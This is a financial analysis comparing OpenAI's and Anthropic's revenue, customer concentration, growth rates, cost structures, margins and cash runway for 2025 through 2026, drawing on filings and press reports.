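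SoftBank's payment is the more important of the two. In February 2025 SoftBank announced that it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group of companies, and the $867 million was probably part of that spending. SoftBank also committed to invest tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI that year. Such a large investor gains when OpenAI's sales and valuation rise, so its purchases are weaker evidence of demand than those of an unconnected customer. SoftBank may well have found the products useful, but its payment doesn't show whether it would have bought as much without its stake.

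Microsoft's payment is less of a concern if it was a share of Azure sales. In that case the money originally came from Azure's customers, who had no stake in OpenAI's success.

Without SoftBank's money, OpenAI's revenue would have been 6.6% lower, at $12.2 billion. Unlike the change from gross to net reporting, removing this revenue would also affect the operating loss. If OpenAI's costs had stayed the same, the loss would have grown to about $21.8 billion. It would probably have grown by less, since OpenAI also spent money serving SoftBank.

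### Anthropic's largest customers

Anthropic depended far more than OpenAI on a few buyers. McEachran reports that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which is about $550 million apiece. Their combined $1.1 billion was close to the $1.17 billion that SoftBank and Microsoft paid OpenAI, but it made up almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

The filing does not name the two customers. Accounting rules allow a company to report a customer's share of sales without naming the customer, as Cape Fear Advisors explains. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026) cites an earlier report by *The Information* that some investors suspected they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two popular coding tools. Neither has been confirmed.

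If the investors guessed correctly, the risk is greater than the percentages alone indicate. Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so their users can switch models without changing tools. Anthropic also competes with both through its own programming tool, Claude Code. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's revenue would have come from an investor's subsidiary.

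Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers has since fallen. *The Information* reported that the top two brought in about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $4 billion, a level it reached in mid-2025. That would be 30% of the total, compared with 24% for the full year. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together accounted for about 25%.

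OpenAI's revenue is probably less concentrated than Anthropic's, because OpenAI sells mainly to consumers. Subscribers can cancel in any month, but losing any one of them barely reduces its revenue. Zitron's article doesn't give the share of revenue that comes from OpenAI's largest business customers, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

### How firmly Anthropic's customers are committed

Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use. About $3.8 billion of its 2025 revenue came from usage fees and $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界. Anthropic expects usage fees to supply the vast majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future.

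Usage fees rise quickly when customers find more work for the models, which helps explain how Anthropic's sales could grow so fast, but they can fall just as quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A customer who moves half of its work to a cheaper model can halve its bill without cancelling anything.

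Anthropic has been trying to make its revenue more predictable by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, which are services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. That is large relative to its 2025 revenue, but less than two months of sales at its third-quarter 2026 pace.

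Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Better enforcement would reduce those sales, at least at first.

Anthropic also depends on its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. Most of the services sold through their marketplaces go to other buyers, so the 47% share does not mean that two customers supplied nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. But the partners control how easily those buyers can find and pay for Claude, and they also sell competing AI models. The draft S-1 warned that they can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, which could influence how hard they promote its products.

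At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and third parties were responsible for collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic had already recognised this money as revenue, but a dispute with a partner could delay payment.

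## How fast each company grew

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew about 12-fold and OpenAI's about 3.5-fold, but OpenAI added more than twice as much revenue in dollars. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, and OpenAI's run rate stopped rising after September.

### Three measures of 2025 growth

| US$ billion, except multiples | OpenAI | Anthropic |
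|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | 3.70 | 0.386 |
| Revenue, 2025 | 13.07 | 4.59 |
| 2025 revenue as a multiple of 2024 | 3.5 | 11.9 |
| Revenue added in 2025 | 9.37 | 4.20 |
| First half of 2025 | about 4.3 | 1.16 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 8.8 | 3.43 |
| Second half as a multiple of the first | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Anthropic's first-half revenue is the sum of two quarterly figures from different sources. Parekh (2026) cites the S-1 for the first quarter's $376 million in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* gives $787 million for the second. OpenAI's first-half revenue comes from *OpenAI’s First Half Results* by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, who cited disclosures to shareholders. Each company's second-half revenue is its total for the year minus its first-half revenue.

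Palazzolo and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's half-year revenue of $4.3 billion was about 16% more than its revenue for all of 2024. That implies 2024 revenue of $3.71 billion, close to the $3.70 billion in the audited accounts. Reuters could not verify the half-year figure when it came out (Cyprus Mail, 2025), but the accounts later supported it. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for $13 billion in 2025, which it narrowly reached.

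Growth is usually measured as a multiple of the previous year's revenue, which makes companies that start small look faster. Anthropic's $4.20 billion increase would have brought OpenAI's revenue to only 2.1 times its 2024 level, while OpenAI's $9.37 billion increase would have brought Anthropic's to 25 times its 2024 level.

Comparing dollar increases, by contrast, favors larger companies. A company with $10 billion of revenue adds $1 billion by growing 10%, while a company with $500 million has to triple its revenue to add as much. OpenAI's larger increase therefore shows that it was still the bigger business in 2025, but not that it captured more of the market's growth than its size would suggest.

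Comparing the two halves of 2025 avoids measuring growth from the very small 2024 base. OpenAI's revenue doubled from the first half to the second, and Anthropic's almost tripled. Over a full year, those rates would compound to about 4.2 times for OpenAI and 8.7 times for Anthropic. That gap is much narrower than the one between their growth from 2024 to 2025, which was 3.5 times for OpenAI and 11.9 times for Anthropic.

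Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth rate fell during 2025, a change that half-year totals can hide. Revenue rose 109% in the second quarter, 76% in the third and about 48% in the fourth.

### How much the small base explains

Comparing the companies when they were the same size is a fairer test of speed. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts OpenAI's run rate at $200 million in 2022, $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. Assuming these are year-end figures and the run rate grew at a constant percentage rate within each year, OpenAI passed $1 billion around September 2023 and $9 billion around May 2025. It took about 20 months to grow by the same amount as Anthropic did in 12.

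Anthropic's smaller starting revenue explains part of why it grew faster than OpenAI, but not all of it. Anthropic's revenue multiplied by 9.4 in 2024, from $41 million to $386 million, and by 11.9 in 2025, although growth usually slows as revenue rises. By 2025 many businesses were already used to paying for AI models, an advantage OpenAI had lacked when it was the same size.

A shortage of computing capacity may also have limited OpenAI's growth. According to LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, Friar wrote that revenue had closely tracked computing capacity, which rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. That 3.2-fold increase nearly matches the 3.3-fold rise in the run rate. This could be because OpenAI could sell more only when it added servers, or because it added servers to keep up with demand.

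### Whether the 2025 figures predicted the overtaking

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was 2.85 times Anthropic's. For Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in 2026, its growth multiple had to be more than 2.85 times OpenAI's. In 2025 it was 3.4 times OpenAI's, so repeating that year's growth in 2026 would have put Anthropic about 20% ahead. Other ways of projecting 2026 revenue from the same figures give different results.

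| Assumption for 2026 | OpenAI revenue, US$ billion | Anthropic revenue, US$ billion | When Anthropic overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats its 2025 multiple | 46 | 55 | 2026 |
| Each adds the same dollars as in 2025 | 22 | 9 | Never |
| Each keeps its growth from half to half | 54 | 40 | First half of 2027 |

Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 would have been even less useful for predicting which company would lead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly three times its level a year earlier. That puts the third quarter of 2025 at roughly $3.5 billion and leaves about $5.3 billion for the fourth, an increase of around 50%. Anthropic's revenue grew 48% in the same quarter. Anyone who extended those two rates would have expected OpenAI to stay ahead.

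The 2025 figures showed that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI, but they didn't make it the obvious forecast. If both run rates had kept growing at their 2025 pace, Anthropic's would have passed OpenAI's around October 2026. It was already ahead by April, at $30 billion to OpenAI's $24 billion.

If each company had kept growing at its earlier half-year rate, OpenAI would have made about $17.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic about $10.1 billion. Instead, OpenAI made $12.4 billion and Anthropic $16.3 billion. OpenAI fell short of its trend by nearly as much as Anthropic exceeded its own, so OpenAI's slow start to the year contributed almost as much to the early crossover as Anthropic's acceleration did.

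Anthropic will almost certainly finish 2026 with more revenue than OpenAI. OpenAI made about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and a run rate of $50 billion would add about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, for a total of roughly $35 billion. Anthropic had already made $33.2 billion by September, so it would finish ahead even if its fourth-quarter revenue fell by almost 90%.

### The crossover in the second quarter of 2026

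| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI revenue, US$ billion | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic revenue, US$ billion | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | about 7% (estimate) | 4.7 | 131% |
| **Second (crossover)** | 6.7 | 18% | 11.6 | 144% |
| Third | 10.0 | almost 50% | 17.0 | 47% |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings, while OpenAI's were leaked. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the leaked figures for the second and third quarters. OpenAI's revenue reportedly grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, which implies about $5.7 billion in the first. Sacra gives the same first-quarter figure, and it is consistent with The Information's headline, *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*.

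Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter. Anthropic counts the full value of some sales made through partners, while OpenAI subtracts the partner's cut from such sales, so the reported figures exaggerate Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic's partners kept the same cut as in 2025, its revenue after subtracting that cut was about $10.7 billion for the quarter, still $4 billion more than OpenAI's.

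Adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards gives a closer result. Several news outlets reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that this number came from trying to count partner sales the way Anthropic does, because investors wanted a direct comparison. By OpenAI's usual method, the run rate was $50 billion.

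Raising OpenAI's second-quarter revenue by the same 40% gives about $9.4 billion, which is below Anthropic's $11.6 billion, so Anthropic still overtakes OpenAI in the second quarter. The 40% may well be too high for that quarter, since the equivalent adjustment for 2025 was about 9%.

The $70 billion figure could still have misled anyone who compared it with Anthropic's quarterly results. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than OpenAI's adjusted run rate, but this again compares one company's run rate with the other's recognised revenue.

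Anthropic's lead stopped growing in relative terms after the second quarter. Its revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's in both the second and third quarters, although the difference in dollars rose from $4.9 billion to $7.0 billion.

### What drove Anthropic's growth, and why it slowed

Parekh attributes Anthropic's rise to two products: Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Cowork, which does other office work. Claude Code's run rate passed $1 billion in November 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to inter.capital. The site also cites surveys in which Claude handled 42% to 54% of businesses' AI coding work and OpenAI's models handled about 21%.

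Claude Code's own sales account for only a small part of Anthropic's growth. Its $2.5 billion run rate in February was about 13% of the company's annualised revenue for that quarter. Coding as a whole contributed more, because other companies pay usage fees to build Claude into their programming tools.

Much of the growth came from customers that Anthropic already had. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year ago, so 900% means the group spends nine times as much. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue rose to 12.3 times its earlier level over the same year. If the 900% applies to all of its customers, those from a year earlier supplied nearly three quarters of its third-quarter revenue. However, companies define the measure differently and often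 leave out individual subscribers.

Anthropic's growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. This was partly because revenue was growing from a larger base. Another quarter of 144% growth would have required revenue of $28.2 billion. But Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

Price cuts were a minor cause. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, though this probably overstates their effect because lower prices encourage customers to use more. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have pressured Anthropic to lower its prices.

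Anthropic had warned in its S-1 that growth might slow significantly as its revenue base grew and the market matured. Third-quarter growth was still very high, at 47%. Four quarters at that rate would multiply revenue by about 4.7, which is faster than OpenAI grew in 2025.

### OpenAI's rebound

OpenAI's growth, by contrast, accelerated for most of 2026, from about 7% in the first quarter to 18% in the second and almost 50% in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for business products and newer models.

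OpenAI's management gave a similar explanation. Quartz (2026) reports that in July Friar and board chair Bret Taylor credited the company's momentum to the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex when speaking to employees. Two of these three products compete directly with the Anthropic products that Parekh credits. OpenAI had sold mainly to consumers, but Sacra estimates that business customers now supply more than half of its revenue.

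The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's report of the third-quarter results, also mentions "aggressive price cuts". After a 30% cut, for example, a company needs 43% more usage just to earn the same revenue. OpenAI's sales rose by almost half in the quarter, so usage of the products whose prices it had cut must have grown considerably faster than that, unless other products made up the difference.

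### OpenAI's stall in October and November

The rebound did not last. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below what the company had expected internally.

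A 20% shortfall implies that OpenAI had planned for a run rate of about $62.5 billion, a rise of 25% in two months. Its run rate had also risen 25% between July and the end of September, from $40 billion to $50 billion, so OpenAI seems to have expected the summer's pace to continue.

If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will still be about 25% higher than its third-quarter revenue, because sales were rising during the third quarter. The quarterly growth rate would then halve, and any further slowdown would show up in early 2027.

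The *Journal*'s sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Forlini describes it as at least part of the cause. According to Landymore's (2026) summary of the same report, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, the model caused most of the problem. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked GPT-6.2, though one who preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. A few testers' opinions are weak evidence of what millions of customers think, but the sources inside OpenAI had access to its sales figures.

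Forlini also points to new competition from Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, but both arrived too late to explain much of the stall. Google released Neon in late November, when the two months were nearly over, and Amazon released Ergo in December. They are more likely to affect OpenAI's sales in the months ahead.

Some uncertainty comes from the run rate itself. Landymore writes that OpenAI calculates it by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of the coming year's usage based on recent data. A brief dip in usage could therefore lower the run rate. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

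OpenAI did not dispute the $50 billion in its reply to Forlini. It said that it was "rapidly growing" and becoming more diversified, that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. It also pointed to its cybersecurity products. The doubling happened before the stall began. If business sales kept rising in October and November, sales to consumers must have fallen for the total to stay flat.

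OpenAI's priorities appear to have changed since then. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), published on 6 December, describes a report that the company wants employees to focus on raising short-term revenue instead of adding users.

Anthropic's third-quarter results and its amended filing of 2 November don't show whether OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic or demand weakened for both companies. The results stop at the end of September, just as OpenAI's stall began, and the filing left the run rate for the end of October blank.

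## What each company spent its money on

OpenAI spent $33.98 billion running its business in 2025, and Anthropic spent $12.65 billion. Their operating losses that year were similar relative to revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was close to breaking even, while OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

### OpenAI's costs

OpenAI reports its costs by purpose. Cost of revenue is the direct cost of providing the service, mainly the servers that handle customers' requests. Research and development covers work on new models and products. It normally includes the cost of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data before customers can use it.

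| OpenAI, US$ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 costs | Charged by Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 22% | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 56% | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 17% | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 5% | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 33.98 | 100% | 17.21 |

Research and development made up more than half of OpenAI's spending. This was more than the company's entire revenue in both 2024 and 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Sales and marketing grew fastest, to more than five times its 2024 level. The other three expense categories grew more slowly than revenue.

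Half of OpenAI's costs were charges from Microsoft, which rents servers to the company and owns about 27% of it. Microsoft's charges made up 81% of the cost of revenue and 55% of research and development spending. Zitron infers that the $10.59 billion research charge was most likely for training models. That is plausible, since compute is the main thing OpenAI buys from Microsoft, but researchers also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products.

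Some of the $17.21 billion was probably not for servers, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft a share of its revenue. Press reports have put that share at 20%, which would have been about $2.6 billion in 2025. It could be counted under either cost of revenue or sales and marketing.

At the end of the year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion of these charges, or roughly two and a half months' worth.

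### Anthropic's costs

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure costs separately. According to Dina, Reuters found in the draft filing that these costs came to $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure.

| Anthropic, US$ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | about 2.4 | 7.33 | 58% |
| Everything else | about 0.9 | 5.32 | 42% |
| Total | 3.37 | 12.65 | 100% |

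The leaked compute figure fits the public filing. Sacra puts compute spending at $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.95 billion for the fourth quarter. Revenue in that quarter was $2.04 billion, or 69 cents for each dollar spent on compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports the same ratio from the filing.

Computing infrastructure made up 58% of Anthropic's spending. Deutscher wrote that it accounted for more than 91% of the company's operating loss, but that percentage is compute divided by the loss, which is misleading because revenue had already paid for some of the costs.

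"Everything else" includes salaries, pay in shares, marketing, administration and roughly $351 million in fees to Anthropic's cloud partners. These costs rose more than fivefold in a year, much faster than compute, and most of the rise came in the second half. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion (Parekh, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, 2026) and compute costs of $2.33 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its other costs were therefore about $0.9 billion in the first half and $4.4 billion in the second.

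A legal settlement probably makes up about a third of the second-half figure. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for downloading pirated copies of their books. Accounting rules normally require companies to record such a cost once it is probable and they can estimate it, which would put it in 2025. Hiring and pay in shares probably make up much of the rest.

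### Why the two breakdowns do not match

A lab that rents $100 of servers might use $60 for training, $30 for paying customers and $10 for free users. In Anthropic's layout, the full $100 would appear as compute. In OpenAI's, $60 would go into research and development and $30 into cost of revenue. The last $10 could go into cost of revenue or sales and marketing, depending on whether the company treats free use as a service or as a way to attract subscribers.

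TechSpot reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in mid-2026 and that only about 50 million of them paid. OpenAI spends money answering requests from the other roughly 94% but gets no subscription revenue from them.

The companies also categorize staff costs differently. OpenAI includes its researchers' salaries in research and development, alongside the servers they use, while Anthropic's compute line excludes salaries. Pay in shares is even harder to locate, because a company that sorts costs by purpose normally spreads it across every department. Anthropic records partner fees as a cost, while OpenAI leaves some of them out of its accounts.

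OpenAI's total compute costs were probably between about $14.6 billion and $26.7 billion, or $1.12 to $2.04 per dollar of revenue. The low estimate counts only Microsoft's charges, without the revenue share, and is probably too low because OpenAI also rented servers from other companies. The high estimate counts all of OpenAI's cost of revenue and research and development, and is too high because it includes salaries. Anthropic spent $1.60 on compute per dollar of revenue, near the middle of that range, so the 2025 figures don't show which company spent more relative to its sales.

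### Whether serving the models is profitable

According to its accounts, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and direct costs of $7.5 billion in 2025. That left a gross profit of $5.57 billion, a margin of 43%, up from 28% in 2024.

OpenAI may make money each time it runs its models and lose money only because it keeps building new ones. Its accounts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the conclusion depends on where OpenAI records the cost of free users.

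If OpenAI records that cost outside cost of revenue, the true margin on serving is lower. The $5.57 billion profit on serving would disappear entirely only if OpenAI recorded that much serving cost in its other lines. Sales and marketing alone could barely include that much, since the line totaled $5.73 billion and must also have covered advertising and sales staff. Microsoft's charges in that line were only $527 million, and counting all of them as serving costs would lower the margin to 39%. Research and development could more easily include the full amount, since Microsoft's charges there were $10.59 billion. If a little over half of that was for answering users' requests, the profit on serving would be gone.

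The revenue share OpenAI owes Microsoft has the opposite effect. If cost of revenue includes about $2.6 billion of this share, servers and other direct costs were only $4.9 billion, and OpenAI kept 63% of its revenue after paying these costs.

OpenAI probably earned more from customers in 2025 than it spent serving both them and its free users. That is an average, though, and OpenAI can make a large profit on light users of a $20 subscription while losing money on heavy users of the same plan.

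A profit on serving models would not be enough to sustain the business. OpenAI's $5.57 billion of gross profit covered 29% of its research and development spending. Customers switch to better models quickly, so a company that stopped training new models would soon lose the revenue from its old ones. At least part of the research budget is therefore a running cost.

Anthropic's gross margin cannot be calculated from its compute spending, because that figure includes both training models and serving customers. Sacra makes the same point about the ratio of revenue to compute. Counting all $7.33 billion as the cost of serving customers would give a margin of minus 60%, which is far too low.

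### The loss on each dollar of revenue in 2025

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, 2024 | $2.37 | $7.72 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue, 2025 | $1.60 | $1.76 |
| Extra operating loss per extra dollar of revenue, 2024 to 2025 | $1.30 | $1.21 |

By this measure, Anthropic was no leaner than OpenAI in 2025. It has a reputation for financial discipline partly because it spent far less, but it also had far less revenue.

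The last row divides the increase in each company's operating loss by the increase in its revenue. OpenAI's operating loss rose by $12.14 billion and its revenue by $9.37 billion. Anthropic's operating loss rose by $5.08 billion and its revenue by $4.20 billion. Both companies lost more money as they grew, even though their loss per dollar of revenue fell.

Anthropic's advantage in that row probably comes from how it counts sales. If it subtracted its partners' fees from revenue in 2024 and 2025, and the partners' cut was the same each year, its loss would have grown by about $1.31 for each extra dollar of revenue, almost the same as for OpenAI.

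Neither figure shows the cost of serving one more customer. Much of the extra spending in 2025 went toward models that the companies expected to sell in 2026, so a company that invests heavily before a jump in sales will look worse on this ratio than one that invests afterward.

Without the $1.5 billion legal settlement, Anthropic's operating loss would have been about $6.56 billion, or $1.43 per dollar of revenue, which is less than OpenAI's $1.60. Counting partner sales net would raise Anthropic's figure to $1.55. The settlement was large enough to account for the whole difference between the two companies' losses per dollar of revenue. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was more efficient, because OpenAI may also have had unusual costs that year.

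### How their results diverged in 2026

The second quarter of 2026 was the first quarter in Anthropic's S-1 with an operating profit. Most of the OpenAI figures are adjusted and come from documents that the *Wall Street Journal* saw and Dina summarised. An adjusted operating margin is operating profit or loss as a share of revenue, excluding items the company chooses to leave out.

| 2026, US$ billion | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter |
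|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Operating result | not reported | −13.5 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.1 | −10.9 | about 2.2 | about 2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |

OpenAI's margin improved in the third quarter because its revenue grew by half, or $3.3 billion. But its adjusted costs rose by a larger amount, $4.1 billion, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion.

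Press reports have also put OpenAI's third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion before adjustments. If that is an operating loss, as the table assumes, OpenAI excluded about $2.6 billion of costs to reach its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI has not published a list of the costs it excludes. Stock-based pay, the item technology companies most commonly exclude, is probably most of the difference, but the $2.6 billion could also include restructuring or legal costs.

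Anthropic's adjusted results exclude pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, according to Sacra. An adjusted margin of 15% on $16.96 billion of revenue is a profit of about $2.5 billion, $3.1 billion better than the operating loss of $567 million. About $2.0 billion of that difference was the cost of a programme in which Anthropic matches donations, and the other $1.1 billion was probably mostly pay in shares. The adjusted results still include all of Anthropic's compute costs.

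Excluding share-based pay is questionable for both companies. Such pay uses no cash, but employees accept shares in place of salary, and issuing them dilutes existing shareholders' ownership. Excluding the donation charge is easier to justify, because Anthropic could end the programme without harming its products.

The choice of measure makes little difference to the comparison. In the third quarter, OpenAI's result was $12.9 billion worse than Anthropic's before adjustments and $13.4 billion worse after them.

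In a statement quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributed its return to a loss to the donation charge and to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments. This compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it made up half of the quarter's compute bill. If the same capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have roughly broken even.

### Why Anthropic came so much closer to breaking even

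Anthropic's spending grew faster than OpenAI's, but its revenue grew faster still. Its costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 5.5 times those of an average quarter in 2025, while its revenue was almost 15 times as large. Over the same period, OpenAI's costs grew to about 2.8 times their 2025 quarterly average and its revenue to three times.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing, attributes its better margin to revenue growing faster than the cost of compute it had committed to in advance. For example, a company that rents servers for $100 million and sells $50 million of services spends $2 on compute per dollar of revenue. If demand rises and it sells $180 million of services from the same servers, it spends about 56 cents per dollar.

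The table's quarterly compute figures are differences between totals that Sacra, EconoTimes and Parekh took from the filings.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, US$ billion | Compute and infrastructure, US$ billion | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.04 | 2.95 | $1.45 |
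| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 |

Anthropic's total costs fell from $2.76 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 92 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Compute accounted for about 60% of that fall, and salaries, marketing and other costs for the rest. Compute spending per dollar of revenue fell by about two-thirds between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

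This process reached its limit in the third quarter, when Anthropic's existing servers were full and it had to rent more at short notice. If compute had stayed at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion, even with the donation charge. Excluding that charge, its other costs rose about 13% in the quarter, while revenue rose 47%.

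Customer mix is a weaker explanation for the change. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, while most of OpenAI's users pay nothing or a fixed fee. This probably helps Anthropic's margins, but Anthropic had the same advantage in 2025, when usage fees made up 83% of its revenue and it lost $1.76 for each dollar it took in. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees made up 79% of revenue, according to Sacra. The mix barely changed, so it can't be the reason the losses almost vanished. Kedrosky also notes that usage fees expose Anthropic directly to falling prices.

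Free users alone are also unlikely to explain OpenAI's losses. Its entire cost of revenue in 2025 averaged $1.9 billion a quarter. Serving free users would have to cost more than five times that amount to account for an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion.

Research spending is a more likely cause. Without research and development, OpenAI's 2025 operating loss would have been $1.7 billion instead of $20.9 billion. That year, Microsoft alone charged OpenAI more for research than Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes. The comparison is less clear relative to revenue, because Anthropic's compute line doesn't separate research from serving customers.

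A research budget doesn't depend directly on how many customers use the finished model, so it tends to take up a smaller share of revenue as sales rise. A budget of $5 billion a quarter would have been half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 29% of Anthropic's.

OpenAI has not published its costs for 2026 by line, but they can be partly estimated from the totals. If serving customers took 57% of revenue, as in 2025, it cost $5.7 billion in the third quarter, leaving $15.2 billion of the total for research, marketing and administration. Those three lines averaged $6.6 billion a quarter in 2025. OpenAI's price cuts may have made serving less profitable, but even if serving had used up all of the quarter's revenue, the other costs would still have been $10.9 billion. Unless OpenAI was serving its users at a loss, it therefore spent at least about 65% more on research, marketing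 and administration than its quarterly average in 2025.

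## Whether each company can pay for its losses

Both companies can pay for their losses in the near term, because in 2026 each raised several times as much from investors as its operations lost in 2025. The compute they have agreed to buy will be harder to pay for. On the estimates below, Anthropic could pay for its commitments through 2030 with the cash it held in September 2026 if its revenue grew about 16% a year. OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 64% a year, or it would need more money from investors and lenders.

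### Why an operating loss is not the cash a company spends

The company in the earlier example has $100 of revenue, $150 of operating costs and an operating loss of $50. Suppose that $20 of those costs is pay in shares, which uses no cash. Customers also pay the company $10 in December for service the following year. It has this cash now, but the money does not yet count as revenue. The company also buys servers for $30. Accountants spread the price of equipment over the years it is used, so if the servers last five years, only $6 appears in this year's costs.

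| Item | US$ |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −50 |
| Pay in shares | +20 |
| Customers' advance payments | +10 |
| This year's share of the servers' price | +6 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **−14** |
| Purchase of the servers | −30 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−44** |

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in or uses up before it buys equipment, and free cash flow is what remains after those purchases. In press reports, "cash burn" usually means negative free cash flow.

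Unpaid bills also make cash use smaller than the loss, but only until the company pays them. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.7 billion.

### How long the cash at the end of 2025 would have lasted

OpenAI had roughly $25 billion of cash at the end of 2025, almost half of its total assets. Dina reports from the draft filing that Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments.

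| US$ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of 2025 | about 25 | 20.28 |
| Operating loss in 2025 | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Years the cash would cover that loss | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Both companies were further from running out of money than the last row implies. OpenAI used only $8 billion of cash in 2025, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that rate, $25 billion would have lasted about three years. Share-based pay probably explains much of the $12.9 billion gap between OpenAI's operating loss and its cash use, but OpenAI has not published a cash flow statement. Anthropic's operations used about $2 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra.

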